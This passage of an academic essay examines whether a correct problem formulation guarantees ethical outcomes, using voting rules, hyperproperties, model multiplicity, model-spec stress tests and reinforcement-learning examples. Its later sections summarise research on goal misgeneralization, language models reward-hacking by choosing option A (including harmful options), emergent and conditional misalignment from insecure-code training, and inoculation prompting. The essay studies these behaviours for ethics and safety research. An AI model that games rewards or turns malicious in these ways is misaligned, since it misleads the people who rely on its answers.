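In the cases so far, a designer with enough foresight could have stated the right problem at the start. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argue in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that this is not always possible. They distinguish "tame" problems, such as a chess puzzle, from "wicked" ones, such as poverty or crime. Whoever sets a chess puzzle can write down everything the solver needs to know. With a wicked problem, what people need to know depends on the solutions they have in mind. Someone who attributes poverty to low wages needs to study the labour market, while someone who attributes it to poor health needs to study hospitals. Nobody could list all the relevant questions beforehand without first thinking of every possible solution.

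The school street is partly like this. A council that plans to close the road will ask about delivery times and exempt vehicles. If it considers organising groups of children to walk to school together, it will ask how many parents could accompany them, and may find that most of the traffic is parents' cars. In that case, even a perfect formulation of the delivery task would have left most of the danger in place, because lorries are a small part of the problem.

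Rittel and Webber add that wicked problems have no natural stopping point, that their solutions are better or worse instead of true or false, and that every serious attempt to solve one has consequences that nobody can fully undo. If a motorway is built in the wrong place, for example, building another one elsewhere costs money and doesn't fully undo the effects of the first.

Design researchers have found something similar on a smaller scale. For *Creativity in the Design Process* (2001), Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross recorded nine experienced industrial designers thinking aloud as they designed a litter system for Dutch trains. The designers' ideas for a solution changed how they saw the problem, and the new view suggested further ideas, so they didn't settle the problem before looking for a solution. Dorst and Cross call this pattern co-evolution. A study of nine designers with one brief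 can't show that every problem has to develop this way, but CarCorp's data scientists worked in much the same way. Their credit threshold came partly from the difficulty of reconciling ranges, and Passi and Barocas conclude that a problem formulation is as much an outcome of the data and methods as of the goals.

A defender of the sufficiency claim can accept all of this, because the formula $S(C)\subseteq E$ does not depend on how the designers arrived at $C$. Even if they try twenty methods before they understand the problem, they can still write down the final version, and any solution to that version may be ethical whatever method finds it. This is a good reply to the finding about co-evolution, which concerns the order in which people work. It is less effective against Rittel and Webber, because a wicked problem has no final version.

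Still, a wicked problem can contain tame parts. "Keep children safe on the way to school" has no complete formulation, but "keep non-exempt lorries off this stretch of road between 8:15 and 9:00" has one, or nearly does. The sufficiency claim is plausible for the second task. The risk is that a firm that can guarantee the lorry restriction will present this as a guarantee that children will be safe.

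### Revising the formulation in rounds

People usually revise an incomplete formulation when something goes wrong. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) base a method for machine learning systems on this idea in *From Failure to Alignment*. They call a complete specification at the start "unrealistic" for such systems because engineers don't program the behaviour directly and the surroundings vary too much. Their method uses Zave and Jackson's entailment, but lets the assumptions, the specification and the requirements all change over the life of a project.

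They demonstrate it on an automatic braking system in a driving simulator. A learned model detects pedestrians and a simple controller applies the brakes. The engineers write a grammar, which is a set of rules for combining pedestrians, surroundings and behaviour into scenarios. An evolutionary search then looks for scenarios in which the car fails to brake. In their tests, these included scenarios with children who appeared small to the camera, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather.

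For each failure, the engineers decide whether the system should have handled the scenario. If so, they can change the system (for example, by training it on more pictures of children), restate the requirement to capture more precisely what people need, or state an implicit assumption, such as a minimum level of visibility. Then they test again.

Bennaceur and colleagues treat a car's failure in extreme fog as a sign that the engineers had not defined the operating conditions well enough. Once the engineers exclude fog, the entailment holds again on paper, but a pedestrian in the fog is safer only if something stops the car from driving there. Keeping the car out of fog is a new requirement on the system or its driver.

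Engineers can also look for false assumptions before anything fails. In van Lamsweerde's obstacle analysis, they suppose that an assumption is false and work backwards to find what could make it so. In the handbrake case, they would find that the air conditioning can also raise the engine speed. He suggests releasing the brake only when the engine speed rises and the air conditioning is off. Read literally, that rule would hold the brake on for a driver who wants to leave with the air conditioning running, so the engineers would need to repeat the analysis. He also suggests giving the driver a button instead.

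Neither technique shows that the search for errors is finished. Bennaceur and colleagues state that they do not claim a complete list of failures, because their search covers only scenarios that the grammar can describe. Their published experiments vary the pedestrian's size and clothing and the weather. Their software would allow a dog on a lead, but the search will not produce one unless someone has thought to include it. Someone must also be responsible for revision. Passi and Barocas cite an earlier warning that teams make many decisions about the problem early and quickly, and rarely re-examine them critically.

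Designers can test and revise a system repeatedly in a simulator without hurting anyone. The evidence for revising the healthcare algorithm, however, came from real patients whom the software had already passed over. A designer who expects to learn from failures therefore has to ask who will be harmed by the early ones, and whether the first version can run where mistakes are reversible.

When a designer revises the problem, each version has its own guarantee, provided that the version is adequate and its assumptions are true. The designer needs to check each revision because a new constraint can make a worse candidate rank first, as the 108-minute cap did with the delivery plans.

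The phrase "whatever method found it" raises a further difficulty, because designers discover what is missing from a formulation by looking at the solutions that their current method returns. If the delivery firm forgets the driver's break, an exact planner returns plan 2, the driver complains, and the firm adds the rule. A rougher planner might return plan 4, which happens to include a break. Nobody complains, and after a year of good service the firm concludes that its formulation is sound. When it installs a better optimiser, it gets plan 2, which has no break. The year of service tested the formulation only on the plans that the old planner tended to find, so a firm that relies on revision has to test the formulation again whenever it changes the algorithm.

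## When a correct problem leaves the ethical outcome open

Underdetermination occurs when a problem formulation admits several solutions that differ in morally relevant ways. For example, a delivery firm can correct its assumptions, add the driver's break and revise its rules until everyone agrees that the formulation is correct. Several plans may still solve the problem equally well while treating people differently, and the plan that the planner returns then determines how they are treated.

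How much this weakens the sufficiency claim depends on the solutions. If some are unethical, the formulation is inadequate and the claim is false, even though each requirement in the formulation is correct. If all are permissible but favour different people, the claim is true, but the choice of method still matters morally.

### Three ways to count nine votes

Nine parents are electing the chair of a school committee from three candidates. Their ballots are as follows.

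| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The committee asks an analyst for a counting rule that meets three requirements. It must treat voters alike, so that the result stays the same if two people swap ballots. It must treat candidates alike, so that if two candidates swap places on every ballot, they also swap places in the result. And it must respect unanimity, so that if every voter prefers one candidate to another, the second can't win.

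Under plurality voting, the candidate with the most first choices wins, so A wins with four votes to B's three and C's two. In a two-round vote, the top two candidates, A and B, go to a run-off. C's two supporters move to B, who beats A by five to four. The Borda count gives two points for each first choice and one for each second choice, so C wins with 11 points, while A and B get 8 each.

All three rules meet all three requirements but elect different chairs, so whoever chooses the rule determines the winner. The results are not morally equivalent. Five of the nine voters rank A last, and A would lose a head-to-head vote against either rival. C would beat A by five to four and B by six to three, but only two voters rank C first. Parents could reasonably object to any of the three winners, and they could not use the agreed requirements to settle the dispute.

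*Is there an Ethical Operational Research?* lists adopting the Borda rule among the "technical" choices that analysts make and clients mostly can't control. The committee may never learn that its analyst made a choice.

### A specification that permits any output bit

Software engineers have a precise account of which requirements hold no matter how programmers implement a specification. Programmers often start with a loose specification and narrow it in steps until a computer can run it. Each step may remove permitted behaviours but must not add any.

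Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, represent a system as the set $T$ of its possible runs. A requirement on single runs is a set $P$ of acceptable runs, and the system meets it if $T\subseteq P$. An implementation has a set of runs $T'\subseteq T$, so

$$T'\subseteq T\subseteq P,$$

and the implementation meets the requirement too. "No lorry uses the school street during the closed hours" is a requirement of this kind. If every run that the specification permits obeys the closure, no programmer can break it by choosing among those runs.

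Other requirements concern the set of runs as a whole, and Clarkson and Schneider call these hyperproperties. Their example is a system that stores a secret bit, 0 or 1, and may output 0, 1 or the secret. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the specification meets the requirement that they not depend on the secret. But the specification also allows an implementation that always outputs the secret, which violates the requirement.

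| Secret bit | Outputs the specification permits | Output of the implementation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The specification permits every run of the implementation, but anyone who sees the output learns the secret. An inspector who read only the specification would have found that it did not reveal the secret.

Requirements on averages can fail in the same way. If a specification permits replies after 0.2 seconds and after 1.4 seconds, the mean of the permitted times is 0.8 seconds, which meets a target of one second on average. An implementation that always takes 1.4 seconds obeys the specification in every run but misses the target. Clarkson and Schneider show that every implementation preserves a requirement exactly when removing runs from a system that meets the requirement never causes a violation. The kind of secrecy in the table doesn't satisfy this condition,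 but some stricter security requirements do.

Many fairness requirements are also about sets of decisions. Suppose the council lets its school-street camera either flag or ignore any number plate it can't read clearly. Software that flags every unclear plate from the north district and ignores every one from the south makes only permitted decisions, but it treats the districts unequally.

A defender of the sufficiency claim can reasonably reply that the candidates should be whole programs. Kestrel's *Hyperproperties Project*, led by Alessandro Coglio, developed this idea under the name "pop-refinement". A specification is then a condition on programs, and each step towards the implementation narrows the set of acceptable programs. The final program therefore satisfies every condition that the first specification states or implies. If the engineers write "the program's output must not depend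 on the secret", the leaking program is not a solution. Clarkson and Schneider's result therefore does not refute the claim, but it shows that a designer who wants secrecy or equal treatment has to write it as a condition on the whole system, because requiring each output to be acceptable on its own is not enough.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In machine learning, a model usually counts as a solution if it scores well on test data from the same source as its training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on such data. They trained the same systems repeatedly, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. They then ran stress tests on the resulting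 models to check behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover.

Fifty copies of one image classifier had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures barely predicted how it would compare with the others on pixelated ones.

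Some of the differences matter ethically. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in diabetic patients. The copies' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test, and chance was unlikely to explain this. A clinic with that camera could get a better or worse model depending on the seed. They also trained ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions. For one skin type, accuracy seemed to vary more between copies than chance would explain, though they call this result exploratory. Sampling noise could explain the variation in the other three skin types they tested.

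The researchers measured how strongly each of 100 versions of a language model linked professions to gender. For example, they compared how similar each version rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The versions' scores on the ordinary test of sentence similarity ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Versions with nearly the same test score therefore differed widely in how much they relied on the stereotype.

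In these failures the copies disagree and some behave acceptably, whereas the healthcare algorithm's wrong target would skew every copy in the same direction. D'Amour and colleagues found that the better behaviour need not reduce ordinary accuracy, and they recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour the application needs. Their results therefore count against formulations that consist of a dataset and a score. A formulation that also required good performance on every camera would exclude some of the bad copies.

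### Equal accuracy, unequal effects

The choice among equally accurate models matters in practice under American discrimination law. A firm whose decisions affect protected groups unequally can defend those decisions as necessary for its business. As *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains, a plaintiff can respond by pointing to an alternative that would serve the firm just as well with a smaller disparity. If retraining produces such alternatives, the firm may have a reason to look for them.

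In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) measured how much disparate impact and accuracy vary among models trained on the same data. They used three public datasets on income, employment and mortgages, and three standard kinds of model. For each combination, they repeatedly drew samples of 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models on each sample. They defined disparate impact as the gap between two groups' selection rates, so a lender that approves 60% of one group and 45% of another has a gap of 15 percentage points. The spread between the highest and lowest disparate impact was often about 20%, while the spread in accuracy was almost always below 5%.

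A firm that asks only for accuracy therefore leaves much of the effect on groups to chance. Chance may matter less in practice, because Hays and colleagues expect larger samples to make retrained models more alike, and lenders train on far more data than the study used.

Requiring equal treatment of groups can still leave individuals' outcomes open. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will return to prison. Using records of about 17,500 releases, Singh and Castillo built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similarly small gaps between groups. Every model also had to lower a prisoner's score for progress in rehabilitation. The models still weighted the same facts about a prisoner quite differently. Among people released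 in 2019, two models drawn at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time.

All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of these people. For the other 30% or so, at least one model disagreed, so a prisoner's risk label could depend on which acceptable model the prison installed.

### Written specifications for language models

The documents developers write to describe how their language models should behave can also leave outcomes open. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) counts two such documents that are official, up to date and public, OpenAI's Model Spec and one from Anthropic.

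In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where model specs give too little guidance. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had observed in conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They then used language models to write requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. In one example, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely cut costs by 50%, with no caveats.

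Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. The researchers used the standard deviation of these scores to measure disagreement. Of more than 300,000 requests, over 70,000 produced substantially different behaviour across most of the models.

Different companies have different aims, so comparing five OpenAI models that share one specification is more informative. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with the specification. The table covers 1,000 requests of each kind, and an answer fails if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

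| Result for the five answers | Random requests | Requests on which the five models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

In many of the cases where all five answers fail, Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to contradictions or vague wording in the document. For example, refusing a risky request may break the rule to assume good intentions, while answering it may break a safety rule, so the formulation may have no solution.

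The 17.9% in the first row is the evidence for underdetermination. In these cases, the models gave very different answers and the judges accepted all of them. In one, a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence. All five models declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused. The judges found both responses compliant, so training determined whether the user got any help.

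These figures depend on the judges, who often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. In one case, a home-school science curriculum left out evolution and climate change. One judge accepted it because everything in it was accurate, while another rejected it because the omissions made it misleading. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found a similar problem with 56 rules from a constitution for AI. For 20 of them, a panel of judge models failed to agree in more than half of the test scenarios. When competent readers can't agree on which answers comply, the set of solutions has no clear boundary, and nobody can say whether everything in it is ethical. The requests behind the percentages were also designed to be difficult, so the percentages don't show how often the specification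 leaves the ethical outcome open in ordinary use.

### Adding requirements until the differences stop mattering

Someone who accepts the sufficiency claim can treat all these cases as incomplete formulations. In *Ethical Algorithm Design* (2020), Kearns and Roth argue for completing them. They argue that an optimised model can't be expected to have any property that its designers didn't explicitly ask for. For example, minimising average error tends to produce larger errors for minorities, because they contribute less to the average. Kearns and Roth propose defining each value precisely and including it in the optimisation.

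Their best example of success is differential privacy. It guarantees that someone who sees a program's output can do little better than guess whether the program used a particular person's data. Like secrecy, this is a condition on the whole program, and engineers can prove that a program meets it.

The school committee could also require that any candidate who would beat every rival head-to-head must win. This requirement elects C, but it also excludes the Borda count as a method for all elections. For example, if three voters in another election rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then A beats each rival by three to two, but B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6.

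No list of requirements for a voting rule can determine a single winner in every case if it includes equal treatment of voters and candidates. Suppose one voter ranks A, B, C, another ranks B, C, A, and a third ranks C, A, B. Now rename A as B, B as C, and C as A on every ballot. This gives the same three ballots, cast by different voters. If the rule elected A before, equal treatment of candidates requires it to elect B now, but equal treatment of voters requires it to elect A again because the ballots are the same. The rule therefore has to declare a tie or leave the result to chance. When claims are symmetrical like this, no further requirement can separate them without favouring someone.

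Some added requirements also leave the problem with no solution. Under plurality voting, C's two supporters can get a result they prefer by voting for B, who then beats A by five to four. The committee might want a rule under which such tactics never help. Bellenguez and colleagues note that no voting system can always produce a winner and be immune to manipulation. The exceptions rely on chance. Drawing one ballot from a hat, for example, would elect A four times in nine here.

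Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have reduced the differences between models, since earlier studies that required only accuracy often found more disagreement. They did not test this by removing the requirements. However, *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (2026) cites work in which Long and colleagues found that fairness requirements for groups can make decisions about individuals more arbitrary.

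Adding a constraint such as fairness can either shrink or enlarge the set of models a firm accepts. If the firm's accuracy threshold is fixed, the constraint can only remove models. But if the firm accepts any model close to the best one available, the constraint may lower the threshold. Suppose the best model is 80% accurate and the firm accepts any model within one percentage point of the best, so its threshold is 79%. If the best fair model is 75% accurate, requiring fairness lowers the threshold to 74%. There may be more fair models above 74% than there were models of any kind above 79%.

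The experiments offer a way to find missing requirements. The firm can retrain with different seeds, or compare several methods, to see what its formulation leaves open before the result affects anyone. This finds only the differences that someone thinks to measure.

### A rule for choosing among the solutions

Instead of adding a requirement, a designer can state which solution to prefer when several are equally good. If $g(x)$ measures some harm done by candidate $x$, the new set of solutions is

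$$S'(C)=\arg\min_{x\in S(C)} g(x)\subseteq S(C).$$

Unlike the 108-minute cap on driving, a tie-breaking rule can't make an adequate formulation inadequate, because it selects only from existing solutions. If the delivery firm prefers plans that avoid the school street altogether, it gets plan 4 instead of a tie between plans 3 and 4.

Singh and Castillo propose such a rule for prisoners, in which each person receives the lowest risk score from any model in the pool. They defend it with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and point out that prisoners are the ones harmed when a model overestimates their risk and usually can't see how the model works. The comparison below covers people released in 2019.

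| Approach | People flagged among those who did not return to prison | People missed among those who did |
|---|---|---|
| Single scoring model, average of ten runs | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score in the pool | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The rule spares many people a wrongful high-risk label but misses more of those who later return to prison. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this drawback for public safety. Someone who gives more weight to future victims might prefer another rule, but the prison service can now debate the choice openly, which it couldn't do if the choice depended on a random seed.

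Even with this rule, the solution method still affects the outcome. Adding a model to the pool can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it, so the result depends on which 78 models the search happened to find. To remove that dependence, the rule would have to cover every model that is accurate enough, but Singh and Castillo note that listing them all is generally infeasible.

"Choose the least discriminatory model" has the same weakness, because another round of training might always produce a better one. Hays and colleagues therefore propose a stopping rule. The firm decides how much a reduction in disparate impact is worth and keeps training models until, with high probability, the expected gain from one more is below its cost. In their experiments, the gain per extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and each model cost a small fraction of a cent to train.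 The guarantee covers only the training process the firm chose, so a different process or better data might still yield a fairer model.

A single rule can also do harm when everyone adopts it. Suppose half of the equally good hiring models would reject an applicant. If ten employers all use the same rejecting model, she gets no offers. If each employer independently picks one of the models at random, the chance that all ten reject her is 1 in 1,024. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) describes proposals to use randomness like this, including one that randomises decisions about the people on whom the models disagree most. Singh and Castillo are wary of randomisation because the people involved often dislike it.

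### Differences within the permissible

The remaining reply is that the solutions do differ, but that this is not a fault. Several options are often morally permissible, and a firm that may choose either of two good plans does nothing wrong by letting its software pick. On this view, the sufficiency claim means only that every solution is permissible, and the choice among them may be left to the method.

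This reply is sound when all the solutions are permissible, but deciding whether they are takes moral judgement. Some people would say a bare refusal to the user who asked about self-defence is acceptable, though less kind than the alternative. Others would say it is wrong to leave someone in danger without any suggestion. If they are right, the specification is inadequate and the reply doesn't apply.

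Permissible choices can also add up to an impermissible pattern. Suppose two drivers share the firm's deliveries and one of the two rounds involves far more heavy lifting. Either driver may take that round on any day, but if the planner breaks the tie by choosing the first name on its list, the same driver does it every day. The year's schedule is then unfair even though each day's plan is acceptable, for the same reason that permitted outputs could reveal the secret bit. Totals can also hide such burdens. In the Ethical Gathering Game, the weakest agent did worse although the ethical totals were almost equal.

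A tie-breaking rule therefore belongs in the problem if someone could reasonably complain when a new algorithm broke the tie differently. The heavy round meets this test, so the firm should write the rotation into the task, where it will apply to any planner. The choice of counting rule and the treatment of prisoners on whom the models disagree also meet the test. If two plans differ only in the order of two identical stops, nobody has reason to complain, and the firm can leave the tie to the method.

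It also matters when the nine parents choose a counting rule. Before the vote, they can discuss whether first choices should count for more than broad support. Once they have seen the ballots, anyone who argues for a rule knows which candidate would win under it.

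## When the method does not solve the problem it was given

A rule for breaking ties is useful only if the planner finds the tied plans. Premise 5 of the argument for the sufficiency claim holds only if the method returns an actual solution to the formulation. Planners and learning algorithms often return only approximate solutions, and an approximate solution to a good formulation can still be unethical.

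### One per cent short of the best policy

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* uses an ethical weight of 0.71 in the Public Civility Game. At that weight, the regimented policy, which ignores the bin, scores only about 1% less than the ethical policy, so a nearly optimal learner can end up with the regimented one.

The designer can widen the gap by raising the weight.

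| Ethical weight | Ethical policy | Regimented policy | Gap | Gap as a share of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.294 | 2.27 | 0.024 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.99 | 2.27 | 0.72 | 24% |
| 2 | 5.39 | 2.27 | 3.12 | 58% |

A designer who knows how far the learner may fall short can include that in the calculation. Suppose the learner always comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best score. As in the proof of Theorem 1, let $\pi$ be an ethical-optimal policy and $\rho$ an unethical one, with task total $V_0$ and ethical total $G$. The weight then has to satisfy

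$$w > \frac{V_0(\rho)-V_0(\pi)+\varepsilon}{G(\pi)-G(\rho)}.$$

For the two policies in the table and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, the right-hand side is $(1.68+0.5)/2.4$, or about 0.91.

Occasional lapses are possible even when the gap is wide. An agent that follows the regimented policy on a share $q$ of runs and the ethical policy on the rest loses only $q$ times the gap in score. A learner within 0.024 of the best score may ignore the bin on every run at a weight of 0.71, and on up to 0.8% of runs at a weight of 2. Raising the weight makes lapses rarer, but at any weight, an agent that lapses rarely enough still scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

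Large weights reduce individual returns in the Ethical Gathering Game. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues also warn that too large a weight can prevent agents from learning their own task at all, and that paying out rewards may cost money once the agents are in use. But the lowest weight that works leaves little margin. For the population with two efficient agents, a weight of 2.5 passed their test and 2.34375 failed.

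Their test also tolerates a small shortfall in total ethical reward. For this population, the final trained agents earned about 38, compared with about 40 for the reference policy. By the strict definition they were not fully ethical, yet all five agents survived in every run. The shortfall did little harm here because the ethical reward comes from many separate donations, and missing a few of them rarely leads to a death. The civility game, by contrast, has only one piece of rubbish, which the agent either puts in the bin or doesn't.

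### Problems too large to solve exactly

For some problems, no method can reliably find the best solution in the time available. Stenseke considers an agent that must choose the best plan from $n$ possible actions, when the value of a plan can differ from the sum of the values of its actions. He assumes the agent can consult an oracle that instantly reports the moral value of any plan. The agent still has to ask about every plan, and there are many more plans if the order of the actions matters.

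| Possible actions | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

At a billion plans a second, the last figure would take about 210 years.

A real agent has no oracle to tell it what its actions will cause, so it must estimate their effects. A common tool for this is the Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of events depend on one another. Calculating exact probabilities in such networks is intractable in general, meaning that no known method stays fast as the network grows. Stenseke reports that approximating them is intractable too. If the agent can see only part of its surroundings and has no time limit, finding the best policy is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

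That conclusion is sound for a machine that must handle every moral problem, but it applies less to a machine with one narrow job. These results concern the hardest cases, and a firm with four possible actions needs only 64 checks. Stenseke grants that small problems may cause no trouble in practice, and that machine learning often succeeds where theory gives little reason to expect it. He also points out that fast methods exist for restricted networks, such as those without probabilities near 0 or 1, though the restrictions may not fit the real situation.

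Perrier distinguishes efficiency from feasibility. A calculation can be efficient in theory and still take too long for the decision. A planner that needs ten minutes is no use to a driver approaching a junction, so the firm installs a heuristic, a shortcut that usually gives a good answer but doesn't guarantee one. Two heuristics given the same problem and the same ten seconds can return different plans, so the choice of heuristic can determine whether the plan is ethical.

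With hard rules, the planner can settle for a plan that only roughly minimises driving time, but when there are many rules, finding any plan that obeys them all can be intractable. The firm then needs a default for when the planner runs out of time, such as keeping the lorry parked, and has to check that the default is acceptable, which it wouldn't be if the lorry were carrying urgent medicine.

### A correct specification and a different goal

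A learner can also do very well in training and go wrong afterwards, because training covers only some of the situations in the designer's problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) studies one form of this. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system receives correct feedback in training but acts in new situations as though it were pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. The system must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. A robot that gets stuck in a corner has failed to generalise, but it hasn't misgeneralised a goal. In specification gaming, by contrast, the stated objective is itself flawed.

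In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent on a grid earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples afterwards. One agent was trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then tested on episodes of 200 steps. After it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps did not make this mistake and behaved almost exactly like one trained on episodes of 200.

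The rewards were correct throughout, and none was for picking up a shield. Whether this breaks premise 5 depends on which problem the agent was meant to solve. If it was the 200-step game, the agent's policy is not optimal, so the method did not solve the problem. If it was the 25-step game, the policy is close to optimal, and the fault is in the formulation, which left out the situation without monsters. A designer who wants to rely on premise 5 has to formulate the problem to cover all the situations in which the system will operate. Good training scores are then only weak evidence that the learner has solved it.

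Better labels don't remove this ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained to predict whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn either to predict correctness or to predict what the human engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different predictions for code whose faults the engineer would miss.

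The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts the best-known example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran a similar experiment on language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. The models were correctly rewarded for each right answer, but they received the same reward whether they solved the problem or simply chose A. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. The accuracy of one model, Llama 3.1-8B, fell from 82% to 31%, and the share of questions on which it chose A rose from 26% to 94%.

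Some of the models could still do the mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong option on about 66% of the questions even though its written reasoning supported the correct answer, according to a judge model. After training with shuffled options, that figure was 6%. A stricter check, which looked only for the right final number in the reasoning, gave 19% instead of 66%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Either way, these cases meet Shah and colleagues' condition that the system keeps the ability it fails to use.

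The habit also affected the models' answers when Mishra and colleagues gave them a single moral choice, between a harmful option and honest work. The worst-affected model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. Anyone who happened to list the harmful option first would usually have got a harmful answer, even though the model had learned no preference for harm.

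Larger Qwen models mostly did not learn the shortcut, although they were trained with the same questions, rewards and learning algorithm. The formulation therefore did not determine which policy a model would learn, which depended instead on what the model was like before training. Further training on shuffled questions corrected some models more than others. After it, two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of general-knowledge questions, though this is a rough estimate because the test had only 50 questions.

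### The order of training

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, each with its own objective. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the lasting effects of earlier stages. They trained agents to find an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them again with a second object as the goal. Afterwards they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

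The agents still tended to pursue features of their first goal, even when those features were irrelevant to the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as their shape, the agents learned less about what was new in the second. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably. Two agents can do well at the same current task, yet behave differently in a new maze because of what they learned earlier.

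Their behaviour was still largely predictable. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent and used the scores to predict choices they had held back, correctly identifying the more frequently chosen object in about 90% of cases. They also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences with good accuracy from its training history alone. A designer might one day use such a model to forecast what a training plan will produce, although the experiments used an 8-by-8 maze, which is much simpler than a chat assistant's task.

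The effects of early training don't always last in language models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it less aligned in situations close to those documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was later trained in reasoning. Training on documents about well-behaved AI made no substantial difference in more realistic tests. Whether an early stage matters seems to depend on the system and on later training, so a developer has to test the finished model.

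### The same answers under a different description

The way a developer describes a task during training can change what a model learns, even if the training answers stay the same. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions too. They repeated the training with one added instruction, "You always speak in Spanish", and removed it for the test. This model almost always answered in English, though it often still used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

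The method is useful when training data contain behaviour the developer doesn't want. Training a model to write insecure code without warning the user can also make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this effect by telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant". Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a companion paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, asked the model during training for code that works only on the given test cases. Across four settings, such requests reduced the learning of unwanted behaviour with little loss of wanted skills.

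Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. The model can then produce the training answers by following the instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to change its behaviour in general. A similar instruction that didn't mention the faults in the code had no protective effect, which supports this explanation.

A defender of the sufficiency claim can say that the instruction is part of the problem, so the two models solved different problems. That is fair, but it means the developer deliberately trains the model on a different problem from the one it will face in use, where the instruction is absent. Premise 5 then can't follow from success in training, because it depends on how the model generalises from one problem to the other.

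The usual test questions can understate that generalisation. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the training data, 25% of the answers were misaligned. The figure was still 22% when only 20% of the training data was insecure code.

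Inoculation had the same weakness. Instructions similar in form to the one used in training could trigger the bad behaviour, even if they meant the opposite. This happened less, but still happened, when the model learned from answers it had written itself or from examples that included reasoning. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) also finds unwanted behaviour under unrelated instructions, and finds that inoculation can make wanted behaviour harder to learn. It reports better results from including a small set of clean examples in varied contexts. As with the monsters, more variety in training helps because fewer goals fit all the data.

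### Putting the guarantee in the method

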